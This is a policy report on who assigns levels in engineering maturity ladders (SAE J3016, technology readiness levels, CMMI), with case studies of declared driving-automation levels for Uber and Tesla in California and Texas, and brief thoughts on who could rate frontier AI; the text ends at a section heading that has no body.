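# Who assigns the level in engineering maturity ladders, and who could assign it for frontier AI

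## Three maturity ladders and the question of who assigns the level

A maturity ladder is a numbered scale that describes how automated, proven or well managed something is. Each level has a written definition, so an engineer and a buyer who have never met can both say "Level 3" and mean roughly the same thing. Three of the best-known ladders cover automated driving, the readiness of new technology and the working practices of organizations, and a different sort of party assigns the level in each. The manufacturer assigns it for driving features. A team of experts, usually assembled by the program's own manager, assigns it for new technology in US defense programs. An appraiser certified by the scale's owner assigns it for organizations. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same choice of who assigns the level, because people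 have begun to write ladders for AI as well.

The driving ladder comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known by its number, J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. It first issued J3016 in 2014 and prepared the 2021 edition with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization.

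A NASA researcher devised the first version of technology readiness levels (TRLs) in 1974, with seven levels, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The US military formally endorsed TRLs in 2001, and the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) sets out how its programs should use them. Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon University and now belongs to the CMMI Institute, a subsidiary of the professional association ISACA.

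| Ladder | What it rates | Levels | Who publishes it | Who assigns the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J3016 | How a driving feature and a human share the work of driving | 0 to 5 | SAE International, with ISO | The feature's manufacturer |
| TRL | How far a technology's developers have demonstrated it | 1 to 9 | NASA, the Department of Defense and other agencies, each in its own wording | Experts whom the program manager usually assembles, with outside review |
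| CMMI maturity level | An organization's working practices | 0 to 5 | CMMI Institute | A certified Lead Appraiser |

### How the levels run

J3016 describes how a human and a machine divide the work of steering, controlling speed, and watching and reacting to the road. At Level 0 the human does all of it. A Level 1 feature takes over either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature takes over both, but the driver still watches the road and supervises. From Level 3 upward the system does all the driving while it is switched on. At Level 3 a human must be ready to take over if the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can handle. A Level 4 feature instead gets the vehicle to a safe state without help, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder. Features at Levels 1 to 4 work only under certain conditions, such as particular roads, speeds or weather, and Level 5 removes those restrictions.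 Levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance and Level 4 automated parking.

SAE International does not treat a higher level as a better one. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to engineer.

TRLs do rank technologies, since each level requires a demonstration closer to real use than the one before. GAO describes level 1 as paper studies of a basic concept, puts laboratory demonstrations at around level 4, and reserves level 9 for technology that has worked in its final form on actual missions. Level 6 requires a demonstration in a "relevant environment", meaning one that resembles the conditions of real use. GAO treats level 6 as the usual minimum for moving a technology out of research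 and into a product, but would prefer level 7. Assessors assign these levels through a formal process called a technology readiness assessment, or TRA. They rate each critical technology in a system, such as a fighter aircraft or a telescope, rather than giving the whole system one TRL. A technology is critical if the system cannot do without it and it is either new or being used in a new way.

CMMI rates the organization that does the work. CMMI Institute's *CMMI Levels of Capability and Performance* sets out six maturity levels, each building on the ones below. At level 0, work may or may not get finished. At level 1, it gets finished, but often late and over budget. A level 2 organization plans and controls its individual projects, and a level 3 organization has standards that apply across all of them. Level 4 adds quantitative targets and the data to manage by them. At level 5, the organization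 keeps improving and can adapt to change while staying stable. These levels don't rate individual products, including AI products. CMMI Institute's *CMMI Adoption Guidance* (2026) covers a new Artificial Intelligence Maturity view, but it addresses how an organization builds or uses AI and doesn't assign a level to an AI model.

Levels on the three ladders are based on different kinds of fact. A J3016 level is based on the role the manufacturer designed the feature to play, so a driver who stops watching the road with Level 1 cruise control on is still the driver under J3016. A TRL is based on what tests have already shown. A maturity level is based on how people in an organization usually work, which is hard to see from outside. One way of assigning levels probably wouldn't suit all three.

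### Five jobs, and who holds them

The rated party is the company, program or organization whose system or practices receive the level. The assessor examines the evidence and assigns or confirms the level. Under self-declaration, the rated party assigns its own level and needs no outside approval first. In an independent review, people outside the program examine an assessment that the program made or organized. Under accreditation, a higher body authorizes assessors and can withdraw that authority. For this authorization, the CMMI scheme uses the terms "certified" for individual appraisers and "licensed" for the partner organizations that sponsor them, as CMMI Institute's *Certified CMMI Lead Appraiser* explains.

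The same scale can be used under more than one of these arrangements. GAO distinguishes the formal TRA, which informs a major funding decision, from the "knowledge-building" kind that developers and program managers do on their own work to track progress. Both use the same nine levels, but they have different audiences, so the assessor needs a different degree of independence in each.

It is also easy to speak of "the rater" as though one party did everything, when a rating involves at least five jobs:

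- writing the scale
- gathering the evidence
- assigning the level
- checking the assigner
- acting on the result

A joint working group of SAE International and ISO wrote the J3016 scale, but the manufacturer gathers the evidence and picks the level. J3016 imposes no requirements, so it gives no one the job of checking that level. At the Department of Defense, a program manager supplies the evidence and usually picks the experts who assign the TRLs. The department's research and engineering office reviews the outcome, and another official decides whether the program goes ahead. NASA also calls for an assessment team and a separate independent review team. The CMMI Institute writes its own scale, certifies the appraisers who apply it and sets the qualifications of the auditors who check their appraisals, but the buyers who act on a rating are mostly other organizations.

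Some combinations of these jobs deserve more suspicion than others. A party that both gathers the evidence and assigns the level can leave out an unfavorable test without anyone later in the process knowing. An owner that writes the scale and collects fees from the people who apply it has some reason to keep the scheme popular. But if all five jobs are split up, each handover takes time and loses some of what the people closest to the system know about it.

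### Why it matters who assigns the level

It matters who applies the definitions because they leave room for judgment. NASA (2023), looking back on its efforts to repair its TRL practice, listed among the problems that the definitions were unclear and open to different interpretations. The Department of Defense says that organizations use the phrase "relevant environment" in different senses, even though the step to TRL 6 depends on it. GAO adds that scientists, program managers and systems engineers each view readiness differently, with variable results.

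The resulting errors can lean toward overstating maturity when funding depends on the assessment. According to the Department of Defense, contractors' program managers can be overly optimistic about a technology's maturity before a contract is awarded, when they are trying to secure funding. GAO found that in many programs, overly optimistic assumptions about maturing a technology led to higher costs and delays. That finding concerns optimism in general and doesn't isolate the effect of who assigned the TRL.

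A good deal can depend on who assigns the level. SAE International notes that some US states have laws defining an autonomous vehicle, roughly, as one with a feature at Level 3 or above, so the level a manufacturer declares may affect which rules its car has to meet on the road. In defense, the level affects funding. Under the law as the Department of Defense described it in 2023, a major program could not pass Milestone B, the decision to begin full engineering development, until an official certified that its technology had worked in a relevant environment or granted a waiver. A CMMI rating can help win a contract. The CMMI Institute describes buyers who require their suppliers to adopt CMMI and who rank proposals to eliminate unsuitable bidders. For an AI system, a level can trigger safeguards such as tighter security or limits on release, which may not apply if whoever assigns the level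 settles on a number just below the threshold.

### Ladders for AI

AI ladders come in three kinds, and the most familiar measures general capability. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, used the driving levels as a model for levels 0 to 5 on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. A general system at level 2, "Competent", does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and one at level 5 outperforms everyone. They put the ChatGPT of September 2023 at level 1 and called such placements approximate. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) offers a comparable five-level roadmap for AI that acts in the physical world. The second kind of ladder rates the autonomy of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale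 for Autonomous AI* (2025) runs from AAI-0, for scripted automation, to AAI-4, for "full AGI", and attaches numbers to the steps. An AAI-1 agent must, among other things, handle at least three tools with a success rate of 60% or more when conditions shift mildly. The third kind consists of capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous or advanced ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, at which an AI developer says extra safeguards apply.

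The general-capability ladders took mainly the numbered format from J3016. J3016 levels describe roles and imply no order of merit, whereas Morris and colleagues rank performance by percentile against skilled adults, which an outsider could in principle test. Their paper also suggests that the documentation for frontier models should detail each model's mix of performance levels. Developers normally write that documentation, so in practice this would come close to self-declaration. The case for letting a car maker assign its own level doesn't automatically carry over to AI developers.

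There are three positions on who should assign levels to frontier AI. The position closest to J3016 is that the developer should declare the level, because it knows the system's design and testing best. The position closest to technology readiness is that the developer should organize the assessment and outsiders, perhaps in a government body, should review it before anything important depends on the result. The position closest to CMMI is that a private auditor should award the level under a license, which it can lose for bad work. These positions can be combined, since the five jobs can go to different parties.

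The disagreement is over three questions. The first is whether an outsider can establish the level, or whether doing so requires knowledge that only the developer has. The second is whether an assessor who depends on the rated party for fees, access or future work will skew the rating. The third is whether a careful assessment, which takes time, can keep up with frontier models, which change quickly. Answering one question does not settle the others. For example, an outsider might be able to establish a model's level but finish the work after the developer has replaced the model.

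## The maker declares: how levels are set under SAE J3016

Under section 5 of J3016, manufacturers are responsible for setting a feature's level, choosing the conditions in which it works, and defining how people should use it. The April 2021 edition is still the latest, although SAE International and ISO began work on a replacement in August 2023.

### Working out a level

A manufacturer sets a feature's level by answering questions about what the feature does while it is switched on. The questions cover the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic, which SAE International calls the dynamic driving task. This includes steering, controlling speed, and spotting and reacting to hazards, but not deciding where to go.

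The manufacturer first determines whether the feature controls steering, speed, both or neither, because this separates Levels 0, 1 and 2. To count, the control must be continuous and respond to what happens around the car. Automatic emergency braking is therefore Level 0, because it acts only for a moment. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a set speed whatever the car in front does.

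The next criterion is watching the road, which separates Level 2 from Level 3. A Level 2 feature can detect and react to some things but will miss others. From Level 3 up, the feature does all the watching and reacting, so the person behind the wheel is not the driver while it is on.

The manufacturer then has to decide who takes over when something breaks or the feature reaches its limits. SAE International calls this the fallback. At Level 3 a human, the "fallback-ready user", takes over. This person need not watch the road but must notice and respond to an alert, as people notice a ringing phone without watching it. The system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. At Level 4 the system performs the fallback itself.

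That leaves the conditions, such as types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. To count as Level 5, a feature must be able to go anywhere a typically skilled human could reasonably drive. The reason for a limit also matters. In SAE International's example, a system that can handle every road in the United States but stays out of Canada and Mexico for legal or business reasons can still be Level 5. If the same system stayed out because it couldn't cope with Canadian roads, it would be Level 4, even though an observer would see the same behavior in both cases.

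| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and reacts | Who takes over on failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

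### A traffic-jam feature

SAE International works through the case of a low-speed feature that does all the driving in dense freeway traffic. The feature is at least Level 3 because it does all the driving, and it can't be Level 5 because it works only in traffic jams. It is Level 4 if it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself whenever necessary, and Level 3 if it relies on a human to do so at least some of the time.

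When the jam clears, the car is about to leave the conditions its maker designed the feature for. A Level 3 feature alerts the person in the driver's seat, who has to take over. If nobody responds, the car may stop in its lane with its hazard lights on, but SAE International treats that as an emergency measure outside the level definitions. A Level 4 feature may also sound an alert, but the person doesn't have to respond and could even be asleep, because the car will stop by itself, perhaps on the shoulder or in its lane.

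A Level 3 feature and a Level 4 feature can look almost identical from outside. Both may sound an alert, and both may stop in the lane. A Level 3 feature may even pull onto the shoulder by itself whenever it finds an empty one, but it stays at Level 3 because it can't guarantee a safe stop when there isn't one. A tester who watched it pull over fifty times still wouldn't know whether its engineers were relying on a human to take over the next time. The engineers would know, and whether the person in the driver's seat can safely sleep depends on what they designed the feature to do.

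### Design intent

This is roughly why SAE International holds, in section 8.2, that levels are assigned rather than measured. As a practical matter, it considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively identify or verify a feature's level. The level instead expresses design intent, meaning the role that the manufacturer built the feature to play. The manufacturer draws on what it knows from designing, developing and testing the feature. (The argument may not carry over to AI models, whose developers often have to discover by testing what a model can do.)

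A failure on the road therefore does not lower the level. If a manufacturer designs a feature for Level 5 and the feature encounters a road it can't handle, it does not automatically drop to Level 4. A user's failure doesn't change the level either, so someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still the fallback-ready user. This makes some sense, because if a Level 4 feature dropped to Level 3 every time it failed to stop safely, a passenger could learn after a crash that they had been the fallback-ready user.

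The same rule can protect a bad declaration, because a manufacturer can attribute repeated failures to shortcomings in a feature whose intended role hasn't changed. But design intent doesn't make every declaration correct. In section 8.1, SAE International accepts that someone may reasonably say a feature is Level 3 rather than Level 4 because it occasionally relies on a remote human for the fallback. That objection is based on how the company runs the feature, and it applies however rarely the feature fails.

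Remote staff make the line between Levels 3 and 4 harder to see. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists this boundary and the terms for remote support among the main changes in the 2021 edition. Suppose a driverless car stops in front of an object that it classifies as too large to drive over. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The worker is only assisting, because the car still does the driving, so the feature stays at Level 4. If the design relies on the remote worker to take over the driving when the system can't cope, the feature is Level 3. To tell which level applies, an outsider would need to know what the remote staff do, and the company controls most of that information.

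A test car also keeps its intended level while a human supervises it. SAE International says it is wrong to classify a feature designed for Level 4 as Level 2 just because a test driver has to watch it and sometimes intervene. Otherwise a company could avoid any rules for driverless cars while developing them by keeping an employee behind the wheel. Uber argued something close to this in California in 2016. The drawback is that a company can correctly call a feature Level 4 before it has ever driven without supervision.

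Design intent also rules out fractional levels. A Level 3 feature that can reach a safe stop in most conditions is still Level 3. SAE International rejects both "partial" Level 4 and numbers such as 2.5 or 4.7, because each level strictly divides the work between human and system, and a fraction would leave people unsure which part was theirs. Companies don't always follow the rule. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found suppliers promoting hands-off assistance systems as "L2+". These systems are still Level 2, so the driver must supervise them, but the plus sign suggests something close to Level 3.

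J3016 is voluntary and, under section 8.1, imposes no requirements, so a company that misuses a label breaks no rule that SAE International could enforce. The lack of requirements also protects manufacturers. A feature is not "non-compliant" or "unsafe" just because it turns out to be Level 3 rather than Level 4, since the levels don't measure how well a system performs.

### The case for letting the maker declare

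The main argument for self-declaration is that, if a level depends on what the engineers are relying on a human to do, their company is best placed to know it. An outside assessor would need the design documents, the test records and the reasons behind each limit, and would have to get nearly all of them from the company. The assessor could still catch a misreading of the definitions, but a company determined to mislead could choose which evidence to provide.

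The person in the driver's seat also has to know before setting off whether to watch the road. The manufacturer can make the car match its level because it designs the alerts, writes the instructions and defines proper use. If an outsider lowered a feature from Level 4 to Level 3, the car itself would stay the same. Level 3 requires a human who is ready to take over, but the manufacturer might have designed the car to operate without one.

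This argument only works if manufacturers tell drivers what their role is, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kim and colleagues looked at owner's manuals for Level 2 systems from companies including Tesla, Ford, BMW and Nissan. The manuals used the companies' own names for the systems and left out the SAE levels. That omission doesn't by itself show that the manuals failed to explain the driver's role, because a manual can tell drivers to keep watching the road without mentioning a level. The sample was also small. Kim and colleagues cite a more worrying finding from Harms and colleagues (2021). Before the first car with a Level 3 system reached the European market, 92% of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car. So the declaration may formally define the driver's role while many drivers misunderstand it.

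Self-declaration is also quick. A manufacturer can announce a level on the day a feature is ready and reconsider it whenever new software changes what the feature does. Regulators take longer, even when they try to be fast. In its 2016 *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, promised faster answers to companies building automated cars. It would take 60 days to answer simple questions about how existing rules applied and six months to answer simple requests for an exemption. The agency admitted that the technology could outpace its usual processes.

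Finally, a declaration can carry liability. A manufacturer that declares Level 4 has said that nobody in the car needs to take over, so it would have trouble blaming a passenger for failing to do so. SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal, so any liability has to come from a country's own laws. Where those laws are strong, they give a company a reason to avoid declaring too high a level. They may also tempt it to declare too low a level, because at Level 2 the driver is still responsible for supervising. A company's marketing department will often want a higher level. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how much liability the law attaches to each level.

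### The 2016 federal policy

In that same 2016 policy, the US government made manufacturers responsible for determining the level of each system, in both test and production cars. NHTSA would review their designations and tell a manufacturer if it disagreed. The policy adopted SAE International's definitions. Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* described this as a break with NHTSA's own 2013 wording, which some people had mistaken for a rival standard.

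NHTSA thereby took on the job of checking the levels that manufacturers assigned, but it undertook only to advise. Its guidance was not mandatory, so a manufacturer could in principle reject the advice and keep the level it had chosen.

Manufacturers had to certify that their own vehicles met federal safety standards. A conventionally designed car that met those standards faced no specific federal barrier to sale, even with a feature at Level 3 or above. If a feature was dangerous, NHTSA could use its authority over defects and recalls without first proving that the maker had chosen the wrong level.

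NHTSA also planned to ask companies for a voluntary safety letter about each system at Level 3 or above. The company would state whether it met the guidance in each of 15 areas, including cybersecurity, crash protection and how the system handles the fallback. A named official would sign the letter, which wouldn't prove its claims but would give investigators someone to question later. NHTSA expected the letter at least four months before road tests of a new feature began, and a new letter after any significant update. The Department of Transportation replaced the policy with new voluntary guidance in 2017.

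### Approval before sale

Other governments want to examine a feature before anyone can buy it. China's industry ministry controls which vehicles may enter the market. In August 2026 it announced a mandatory safety standard for cars and trucks with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard takes effect on July 1, 2027, and requires manufacturers to test their systems in simulation, in the field and on the road.

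Companies in China also get permits to test Level 3 cars on public roads well before selling them. Volkswagen has one for the city of Hefei and aims for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). The Chinese carmaker BYD has one for speeds of up to 120 kilometers per hour (TechNode, 2026, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*). European governments also approve systems in advance, including ones that only assist the driver. Finland let a Tesla system onto its roads by recognizing a provisional Dutch approval (Vimal, 2026, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*).

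A government can approve features in advance without the complete test that SAE International considers impossible. The manufacturer can still decide whether it is building a Level 3 or Level 4 feature, and officials can check what should follow from that decision. Under the Chinese standard, for example, a car with a Level 3 system must be able to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. Inspectors can test for that without knowing what the engineers intended.

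## Disputes over declared driving automation levels

In the United States, a company can usually put a driving feature on the road without anyone first approving its level, so disputes about levels tend to start after the feature is in use. Two of the best-known disputes took place in California, where a company could avoid the state's testing rules by describing its system as less automated. Since May 2026, companies in Texas have had the opposite incentive, because only a system of at least Level 4 qualifies to carry paying passengers without a human driver.

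### Uber in San Francisco

On December 14, 2016, Uber began picking up passengers in San Francisco in Volvo SUVs that drove themselves while an employee sat behind the wheel, ready to intervene. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, and Uber hadn't applied for one.

Uber based its defense on state law, which defined autonomous technology as technology able to drive a vehicle without a human controlling or monitoring it. Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving group, argued that the permit rules didn't apply because the cars still needed a person to monitor them. In J3016's terms, he was describing Level 2, and he compared the cars to those with Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that customers were already using without a permit.

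The permit cost only $150, and twenty companies already had one. Permit holders had to report their crashes to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), along with a yearly count of the times their test drivers took over from the system. The DMV published those counts. Without a permit, Uber could start when it liked and didn't have to disclose this information.

The DMV told Uber on the first day to stop until it had a permit, and two days later the state attorney general threatened to take the company to court. Uber, which had said it didn't need a permit, kept driving. On December 21 the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved its cars to Arizona, which didn't require one. It returned to California's roads in March 2017 after getting the California permit.

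J3016 does not support Uber's argument. The 2021 edition's rule on test cars directly contradicts it. The September 2016 edition, which was in force that December, also tied the level to the maker's design intent. That principle is enough to decide the case, whether or not the edition explicitly mentioned test drivers, because Uber wanted cars that would eventually carry passengers with no driver, and the employee was there because the system wasn't finished.

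Under Uber's reading, California's testing rules would also have covered almost nothing, because at the time they required a test driver in every car.

Levandowski's comparison with Tesla is harder to dismiss. An Uber test car and a customer's Tesla could behave similarly on the same street, each with a human watching, but only the Uber car would need a permit. Design intent can justify that difference, but the regulator then depends on each company's account of what it is building.

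A company's account of its own cars isn't always reliable. One of Uber's cars ran a red light on the first day of its self-driving pilot in San Francisco, and Uber blamed the human driver. Two months later, The New York Times cited employees and internal documents in reporting that the car had been driving itself.

### Tesla's city-streets feature in California

In October 2020, Tesla gave a small group of customers a test version of software that could make turns and stop at traffic lights on city streets. The software was part of a $10,000 package that Tesla sold as "Full Self-Driving Capability". The California DMV asked whether the state's rules for autonomous vehicles applied to the feature.

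Tesla's lawyers replied in letters in November and December 2020 that the feature was Level 2. They wrote that the driver had to supervise it at all times and that it might not respond properly to emergency vehicles, construction zones and debris, among other things. They also expected the finished version to be Level 2. This was the most important part of the reply, because Uber's argument had failed on the difference between an unfinished car and the intended finished one, and that difference would not exist for Tesla if its finished product also needed a supervising driver.

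Because Tesla declared its software Level 2, it did not need the permit or have to report counts of driver takeovers for publication. It could also let ordinary customers try out the software in their own cars, whereas a permit holder had to use trained test drivers.

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objected in *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021) that design intent has to be judged by everything a company says about its product, including what it tells customers. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had repeatedly promised cars that would drive without supervision, and Tesla presented the test software as a step toward them. On that reading, Tesla's customers were supervising an unfinished Level 4 system, and California should have regulated it as Level 4.

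Tesla had already answered this objection in its December 2020 letters. It distinguished the city-streets feature from any truly autonomous features it might develop later, and said it would not release those to the public until it had validated them and obtained any permits they required. In a March 2021 call, a Tesla engineer told the DMV that Musk's public predictions did not match engineering reality, according to the department's memo.

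That remark supports Tesla's position on the level, since the level under J3016 depends on what the engineers intended, but it gives less support to the company's marketing.

Later events give Widen and Koopman some support. Tesla built its robotaxi service on a descendant of the same software and now declares that service's system to be Level 4. This doesn't prove that the 2020 declaration was false, because a manufacturer can change its plans, but it does show that a regulator can do little with a declaration of intent if the company can later revise that intent.

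The DMV at first accepted Tesla's position. In January 2022 it told the company that it was reconsidering, citing software updates, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the views of outside experts. But the case it brought that July was about advertising, and accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" because the cars could not drive themselves.

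That charge is almost the reverse of Widen and Koopman's. The DMV's case depended on the cars needing a driver, as Tesla had said in its letters, and the agency faulted Tesla for telling customers something different. Tesla replied that it warned drivers to supervise, that the DMV had known about the names for years, and that the constitution protected its choice of words.

After a hearing in 2025, an administrative judge found the marketing deceptive and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California. The DMV adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of sales. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name of its self-driving package. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, and the suspension never took effect.

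More than five years after the letters, the declared level was still 2. NHTSA, the federal regulator, had meanwhile addressed how the cars drove. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could, among other things, let them roll through stop signs. Neither the recall nor the advertising case required anyone to decide whether Tesla had picked the right level.

### What operators certify in Texas

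Since May 28, 2026, a company has needed an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers or goods commercially in the state without a human driver. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, which created the requirement, takes its definitions of Levels 3, 4 and 5 from the April 2021 edition of J3016. The requirement covers vehicles whose systems are capable of Level 4 or Level 5, so any company that applies for an authorization is in effect declaring one of those levels.

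It doesn't have to write the level down, though. The application asks for contact details and for each vehicle's identification number, year, make and model. According to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the applicant must also acknowledge a statement that each vehicle:

- can obey Texas traffic law
- has a recording device
- has an automated driving system that complies with federal law
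- can reach a safe stop if that system fails
- has a Texas registration and title
- carries the required insurance

The applicant also certifies that it has given the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicle. The authorization is free and doesn't expire.

The promise of a safe stop comes closest to a declaration of Level 4, but the Texas wording is looser than J3016's. Under the Texas definition, "a person or an automated driving system" may bring about the stop, and only someone inside the vehicle counts as a human driver. A company that relied on remote staff to stop its cars might be able to sign that part of the statement truthfully, even though its system would be Level 3 under J3016. The vehicle would still fail the law's separate requirement of Level 4 capability, but no question on the form would reveal this.

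The state checks that the application is complete, and if it is, the department by law "shall approve" it. Several commenters asked for more requirements while the department was writing its rules, according to Texas DMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025). The City of Austin wanted applicants to disclose their SAE level, and whether their vehicles lacked driver controls, so that police and fire crews would know what they were dealing with. The City of Dallas wanted crash histories, and one member of the public thought the vehicles should have to pass a driving test. The department answered that the legislature hadn't authorized it to require any of these.

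The department accepted part of the usual argument for self-declaration. It wrote that companies could ask for more time to update their documents because the authorization holder was "in the best position to know" about its own vehicles. The governor's office reviewed the rules for their effect on competition and was also satisfied. In *Proposed Title 43 Texas Administrative Code Sections 220.23, 220.26, and 220.30*, Gunnels (2025) called the required signature a minimal burden on applicants.

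The signature does have consequences. While the system is driving, any traffic ticket goes to the company that holds the authorization, and each day of operating without one is a criminal offense. The scheme has also made fleet sizes public. On the first day of enforcement, the state's register showed 42 Tesla robotaxis in Texas and 577 vehicles from Tesla's main rival, Waymo, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). No official count of Tesla's fleet had been available outside the company before.

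The department can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its documents, but it must follow a longer process if a vehicle seems dangerous. It must first send a notice with its evidence and allow a reasonable time for repairs. The company then certifies that it has fixed the problem and explains how. The department can suspend or restrict the vehicle only if the company fails to do so, and the company can ask for a review before the decision takes effect. The company can then ask for a hearing, and if the state doesn't hold one within 60 days, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

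The department can start this process against a company only over driving that could cause serious bodily injury, according to Texas DMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), although the police can still enforce traffic law on the road. If a company declared a Level 3 system as Level 4 and its cars had so far driven safely, the department would probably struggle to act.

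### Tesla's Level 4 declaration

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. Less than a month earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not said which automation level its cars would use, and that the city's emergency crews were still waiting for the guides they rely on in an accident.

Tesla has since declared a level in its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), which is dated April 27 and posted on the state's website. The plan describes the Model Y cars in the service as having an SAE Level 4 system. It doesn't cover the Cybercab, a robotaxi normally built without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), dated June 8, calls the Cybercab "an SAE level 4, two-seat autonomous vehicle".

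In Texas, a Level 4 designation allowed Tesla to charge for rides with nobody in the driver's seat, which the Level 2 systems in its customers' cars would not have allowed. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Tesla had not disclosed how it came to certify any of its Austin fleet as Level 4, after telling regulators that most of its cars had Level 2 systems. The Next Web counted 17 known incidents in the service between July 2025 and April 2026, all with human safety supervisors on board and two with minor injuries.

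Those incidents justify close scrutiny of the service's safety, but under J3016 neither a crash nor a supervising employee lowers the level. This rule, which counted against Uber, favors Tesla here.

Tesla's plan for the Model Y is consistent with Level 4. If a car has a hardware or connection problem, it tries to pull over at the nearest safe place. The plan covers all public roads, by day and night, in light or moderate rain, fog and snow. It excludes icy roads and heavy rain, which human drivers often manage, so the system falls short of Level 5. The plan describes only what Tesla designed the car to do, and includes no test results showing how reliably the car does it.

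An outsider can infer a little more from the Cybercab's design. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger has no ordinary way to take over, and it can't be a Level 3 vehicle that relies on the person in the front seat. It could still be a Level 3 vehicle that relies on someone in a remote control room. No Texas official had to settle that question before the Cybercab began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026.

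### The federal audit of the Cybercab

NHTSA opened an investigation of the Cybercab on the day the service began. It concerns the carmaker's own certification that the vehicle meets federal safety standards for equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights. The carmaker declares the automation level separately, and a car at any level can meet or fail those standards.

Tesla certified that the Cybercab met all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit of that certification, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency set out to examine the process and data behind it, including how far Tesla had relied on its own judgment that some standards didn't apply.

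Tesla self-certified the Cybercab, so it did not have to ask for permission. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, also has a vehicle without a steering wheel, but it petitioned NHTSA for an exemption and received approval for limited commercial use in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, drew this comparison but pointed out that self-certification is the normal procedure, not a shortcut Tesla invented. The open question is whether a company can use it for a car that lacks controls the standards mention.

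Tesla says the Cybercab is exempt from the rules on manual controls, according to *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026). The automation level may matter indirectly, because one federal standard requires a foot control for the brakes, and a company could argue that such a rule makes no sense for a car with no driver. NHTSA could reject that argument and still agree that the Cybercab is Level 4.

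The agency itself seems to think some of the standards are out of date. It has begun work on eight new rules, including ones on brake pedals and mirrors, but the existing standards remain in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). Future rules may allow Tesla's car, but the audit is about whether Tesla could truthfully certify it under the rules of September 2026.

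After the audit, NHTSA ordered Tesla on September 10 to give sworn answers to 21 requests. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* that incomplete or untruthful answers could cost Tesla up to $139 million. The order also quoted the federal law that bars a company from issuing a certificate if reasonable care would have given it reason to know that the certificate was false or misleading in an important respect. A carmaker therefore has to do some checking before it certifies. J3016 places no comparable duty on a company that declares a level.

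Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply and got until October 30. The public version of its reply is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). NHTSA's staff can now examine Tesla's reasoning, but competitors, passengers and officials in Austin still can't.

The audit could still have an effect in Texas. One of the six points in the state's form is that the driving system complies with federal law, including the safety standards. If NHTSA found the Cybercab's certificate was wrong, Tesla's statement to Texas might be wrong too. The state could then have grounds to act, but the Level 4 declaration would be unaffected.

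### Which way declarations lean

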